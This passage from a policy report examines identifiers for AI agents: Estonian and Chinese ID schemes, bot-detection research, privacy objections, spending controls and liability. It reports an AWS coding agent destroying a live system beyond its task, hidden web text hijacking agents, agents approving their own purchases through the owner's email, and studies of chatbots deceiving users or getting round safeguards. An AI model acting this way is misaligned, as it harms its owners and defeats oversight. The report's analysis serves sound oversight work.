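Reid and colleagues propose giving each person at most one root credential and tying all of that person's agents to it. The airline could then see that 88 agents had the same owner. But issuers usually rely on a state document, a telephone number or a credit card to establish that someone is a distinct person, and such checks are hard to do on a large scale. They also conflict with the idea of a free, fully automatic issuer. Even with these checks, as *IDs for AI Systems* acknowledges, people could lend their IDs to others, although the risk to their own reputation might discourage them.

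### State schemes in Estonia and China

A state that already keeps a register of its residents has done the expensive part of issuing ID numbers to AI agents. In June 2026, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced that the country would issue them. An agent usually logs in as its owner and can access everything the owner can (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). Michal wants agents to have permissions that their owners can limit and check.

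*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) described the design under discussion in August. A person would request a second code in the same format as the national personal code but from a visibly different series. A separate register would link it to the owner. The owner could grant the code particular rights for a limited time, as an Estonian company does when it lets an accountant file its taxes. Agents would not gain legal personhood.

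In this design, the code belongs to a person's digital double, not to a particular program. The owner could replace one agent with another, or a hosted model with a local one, and keep the same code. This would largely solve the issuer problem for Estonians who host their own agents, because the state rather than a vendor would vouch for the owner. But the code alone would not show which of the owner's agents had acted, or which model it used.

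The plan became narrower in the autumn. *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that only individuals will be able to register at first, with one agent each, and companies will have to wait. Experts feared that the register would create security risks and fail to achieve its aims. The government allowed 12 days for comments on the draft, which drew criticism from practitioners, state agencies and lawyers, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) in the business newspaper Деловые ведомости. The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). The bill would amend the Public Information Act, so it needs a vote in parliament.

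A limit of one agent per person would stop someone from registering 88 of them. It would also be awkward for someone who uses one agent for travel and another for taxes, unless both could act under the same code. The earlier design, as Ilves describes it, would allow that.

China released its first national standard for connections between AI agents on 26 June 2026. Its seven parts cover matters such as identity codes and the use of tools, and it aims to bring all agents into one system of identity management (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*). Unlike Estonia's plan, which is about a person who delegates authority to software, the Chinese standard is about how agents connect with one another. It also aims to make it cheaper for companies to build products from standard components. "All agents" would include self-hosted ones, but Cao's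 article, which draws on the state broadcaster CCTV, does not explain who issues the codes or whether an individual can apply for one.

Estonia answers that question more clearly, but the code may be of little use on a foreign booking site. Daily Baltic describes the register as a way for the authorities to check on whose behalf an agent is acting, and an airline in Portugal might have no access to it.

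## The case against relying on identifiers and intermediaries

### Agents that look like their users

A website can ask for an identifier only if it knows that a visitor is an agent. An agent that uses an ordinary browser and its owner's password can look like the owner, and operators with something to hide have the most reason to set up their agents this way. A software engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought it would be "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, and recommended treating agents as human actors and using the security methods that already work against people.

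When the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser shops on Amazon, its traffic looks like that of a customer using Chrome, according to PPC Land. Amazon's rules have required agents to identify themselves since March 2026, but this requirement does not help Amazon recognise agents that ignore it.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) measured how well a website can detect such agents. Seven agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a site built for the study. Five of the agents were commercial products, and the other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open-source programs that people can run themselves. Six of the seven agents still completed every task when the site used the free AI-bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is in its directory of verified bots, so the block probably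 worked because Manus identified itself. The study did not test Cloudflare's paid products.

They then trained their own classifier on how visitors typed, scrolled and used the mouse, and it distinguished the agents from people, and from one another, almost perfectly. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each button, for example, instead of moving across the page as a person's does. Some agents pasted text into forms, and Manus left only about 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes. A second classifier, which used only details of the browser and computer, scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It often confused agents that ran in similar browsers on the same machine.

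The test favoured the classifier, which had seen all seven agents and all three tasks in training. When the researchers tested it on flight booking after leaving that task out of the training data, the score for behaviour alone fell from above 0.99 to 0.63. Adding the browser details raised it to 0.97, but those details partly reflect the computers used in the study. The main test also included only about 109 human sessions. Even if the classifier made no mistakes on those, it could still wrongly flag up to 3 per cent of people, or as many as 3,000 a day for an airline with 100,000 daily human visitors.

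None of the agents appeared to be hiding. Skyvern's code sets a delay of 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, and Browser Use's sets 18. Anyone who runs these programs can change the delay, although imitating a person's irregular typing would take more work. Websites can respond by comparing more signals. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), for example, covers several kinds of agent and combines browser behaviour with the timing of traffic and features of the encrypted connection. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race.

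A website could instead ask visitors to prove that they are human before a high-risk action. Chan and colleagues considered this in their 2024 paper, but noted that an agent might use forged or stolen documents and that people would lose some privacy. The check would also fail if an agent's owner passed it and then handed the session to the agent.

Defenders of identifiers can reply that many harmful agents belong to people who are not hiding anything. According to Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services received a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. If an agent on a home computer got stuck and requested the Lisbon fares every second, its owner would probably want to know, and an identifier with a contact address would let the airline tell the owner instead of just blocking the connection.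 *FP-Agent* supports this reply by showing that operators who keep the default settings are fairly easy to detect.

However, this reply does not address most deliberate misuse. Incident rates among identified agents would also mostly describe careful or honest operators, so a regulator who treated them as rates for all agents would probably underestimate the risk.

### Privacy and the power to exclude

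To oversee agents, compute providers would have to learn more about their customers. Chan and colleagues warned that providers might infer sensitive information. A handful of companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. Governments could abuse that access, and attackers could steal the data from a provider with poor security. The risk grows as people delegate more to agents, because records of the agents' activity reveal more about people's lives.

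Checks by websites could push people towards a few vendors. If banks and airlines accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would have to accept those companies' terms, including any excessive logging. Someone who needs an agent that works in a language with little training data might find no suitable product. Chan and colleagues also feared that governments or the companies themselves could shape the certification rules against users' interests. This would be especially harmful to someone who runs an agent at home to keep medical records off a vendor's servers, because they would have to give up that protection to book a flight.

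Identifiers could also connect activities that people prefer to keep separate. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of a person who visits several airline websites. The visits reveal little, but their instructions to an agent could reveal that they have a medical condition, a limited budget and a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. No company in the transaction needs all of this information. Flanagan worries that the information that services exchange to trust an agent could let them link its owner's activities across different parts of life.

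This is hard to avoid, because an investigator who wants to connect one agent's orders on fifty sites needs the same link. An issuer could give the agent a different identifier on each site and keep the list that connects them. The sites could then no longer match their records by identifier, but a court could demand the issuer's list or a thief could steal it.

#### The open-web objection

Some digital-rights groups object to websites deciding which software people may use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made this argument when Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined, opposes giving companies "veto power" over how people use public web pages. It warns that Amazon's position could let websites forbid password managers and the screen readers that people with visual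 impairments rely on, and could protect large shops from price-comparison tools.

The brief is about an anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, rather than agent identifiers, but some of its examples show why a duty to identify could do harm. ProPublica journalists used software that posed as an ordinary shopper to show that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. Researchers used automated browsers to send requests to Airbnb hosts and found that the hosts were 16 per cent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. If the software had announced itself, Amazon could have shown it different results and the hosts might have answered differently. A general duty to identify would therefore need an exception for such research, and dishonest operators would also try to use that exception.

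Amazon's letter to Perplexity left room for Comet to keep using the site if it identified itself and followed Amazon's conditions, according to the privacy association IAPP. In its complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon argued that it needs to recognise agents because they can act inside customers' password-protected accounts. Two non-profits, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, supported Amazon on this point in a brief that Koetsier describes in *AI Agents And Identity*. They argue that agents are fast and sometimes unpredictable and should have to identify themselves as non-human.

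Such a label contains no information about the person behind the agent, so it largely avoids Flanagan's concern. It doesn't address EFF's, because a website that can recognise every agent can also block them all, including those that help customers find a cheaper shop.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that Perplexity was unlikely to be liable under the anti-hacking law because users, not Perplexity, operate the assistant. As EFF notes, Amazon may still have other claims. The ruling makes it harder for websites to use this law against developers of such tools, but it does not require websites to admit agents.

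#### Limits on what identifiers reveal

Identifiers can give different parties different information. Chan and colleagues proposed giving each party only the minimum it needs. A government that wants to know how many agents work in finance could receive totals without names. An investigator could obtain a named record by showing a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. The airline needs the passenger's name but doesn't need to know about the job interview. As Flanagan points out, a service can sometimes confirm that an agent has permission to act without learning who gave it.

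Governments could also limit the requirements to dangerous tools and to businesses above a certain size, as Chan and colleagues suggested for a start. US derivatives regulators already do something similar when they collect identifying information about traders whose transactions exceed a threshold.

These limits answer much of the privacy objection, but they mean most personal agents would not be visible. Buying the plane ticket would fall outside the requirement in all four set-ups. One person running a thousand agents on home computers would also fall outside it, unless the rules also covered large numbers of agents.

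### Controls on actions

An agent with a valid identifier can still buy the wrong ticket. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that a website can use identity to establish who is visiting, but not whether to let them in. The owner may never have authorised the purchase, or hidden text on a web page may have hijacked the agent after it received its identifier.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, proposes checks that don't depend on recognising an agent. If an agent presents evidence of who runs it and what its owner allowed, the service should check that evidence and keep a record. The service should also limit consequential actions, whether or not the visitor says it is an agent. It can cap spending, ask the person for fresh confirmation, send a receipt and offer a way to undo the action. Loosemore treats a logged-in session as evidence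 that somebody controls the account, not that a human took the action.

The table applies these controls to the ticket to Lisbon, with invented amounts.

| Control | What it can prevent | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Card limit of $250 | Hidden text tricks the agent into paying $900 | The agent buys a $240 ticket for the wrong day |
| Confirmation in the bank's app | The agent pays a seller the owner doesn't recognise | The owner approves without reading the details |
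| Receipt sent to the owner | The purchase goes unnoticed for weeks | The agent makes the purchase, and the owner must act to reverse it |
| Free cancellation for 24 hours | The owner loses money on a mistake found that evening | The owner finds the mistake at the airport |

Together, these controls would catch many expensive mistakes, and they work the same way for a vendor's agent and a model on a home computer. The confirmation has to reach the owner through a channel the agent can't use. If the bank sends a code by email and the agent can read the owner's email, the agent can approve its own purchase.

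Confirmation also depends on people paying attention. Bollinger and colleagues found in interviews that people review an agent's work less critically as the agent proves useful, so people who are constantly asked for approval may start pressing "yes" out of habit. Loosemore would ask for confirmation only before something unusual or irreversible, which should mean fewer requests.

After a bad purchase, the airline and the bank would also have a record of whether someone approved it. But they would not know which agent or model chose the ticket, so they could not warn other users of the same software.

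The controls give even less protection when the operator is the one causing harm. A reseller whose agents buy up cheap seats would confirm every purchase. A scammer's victim might never have dealt with a service that could impose a cap. Large volumes of legitimate requests are another problem. Loosemore reports that objections to property valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400 per cent after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. Even if the homeowners authorised every objection, the municipality still had to deal with them all. Loosemore is also unsure whether methods that work for payments will carry over to benefits, health or housing.

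Supporters of identifiers can answer that a credential may show what an agent is allowed to do as well as identify it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes credentials that list the permissions a user has given an agent, and a way to turn plain-language instructions into rules that a service can check. An airline could then verify that an agent may buy one ticket to Lisbon for up to $250, and would refuse a $900 fare even if someone had hijacked the agent. Loosemore's scheme includes a similar check, so the two approaches are compatible. But credentials don't help when an agent arrives without one and appears to be its owner. In those cases the airline can rely only on limits it sets itself.

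### Liability and incident reports

Governments could also reward visibility without requiring services to reject unidentified agents, for example by reducing the liability of operators who adopt visibility measures. Chan and colleagues proposed this and compared it with US health-privacy rules, under which complying with certain standards can reduce fines and audits. They also cited the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy, which proposed shielding companies from private lawsuits if they followed good security practice.

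For this to work, the law would have to state which measures count, and operators would need convincing evidence that they had those measures in place before the harm. A log on the operator's own disk would be weak evidence, so the operator might have to send copies to an independent party. Someone must also be able to find the operator. That is fairly easy when an agent buys a ticket with its owner's card, but much harder when an anonymous agent sends scam messages. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. Liability rules can therefore replace identification when an agent visits a website, but someone must still be able to trace the operator later. Liability rules would also do little to deter someone who expects never to be found or has no money to pay damages.

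Reports from people who encounter an agent require less cooperation from its operator. In their 2025 paper on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues considered such reports especially valuable for locally run agents, because no intermediary monitors them and a report may be the only outside record of what happened. For example, an airline employee might notice an agent repeatedly reserving seats and letting the reservations lapse, and could report it even if the model ran on a home computer.

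Public databases of AI incidents already exist, and such evidence can be collected on a larger scale. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, such as deceiving users or getting round safeguards, according to Bollinger and colleagues. But those users could see their own conversations with the AI. A stranger dealing with somebody else's agent receives only a message, a phone call or a series of web requests, and may not realise that an agent is involved.

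Bollinger and colleagues also suggest a database to which operators could volunteer logs from local agents. It could show what normal activity looks like, but malicious operators would not contribute. Reports from outsiders don't need the operator's cooperation, but somebody has to notice the harm and know where to report it. No current system commits a government or company to investigate these reports. A useful system would need a body with that duty, and reports with enough detail to compare, including times, internet addresses and payment records. Other airlines could then search for the same pattern of lapsed reservations, and the police could ask a bank or internet provider for the operator's name. If the operator had used a stolen card and disguised the connection, the airlines might still learn how to block the pattern, even if nobody identified the operator.
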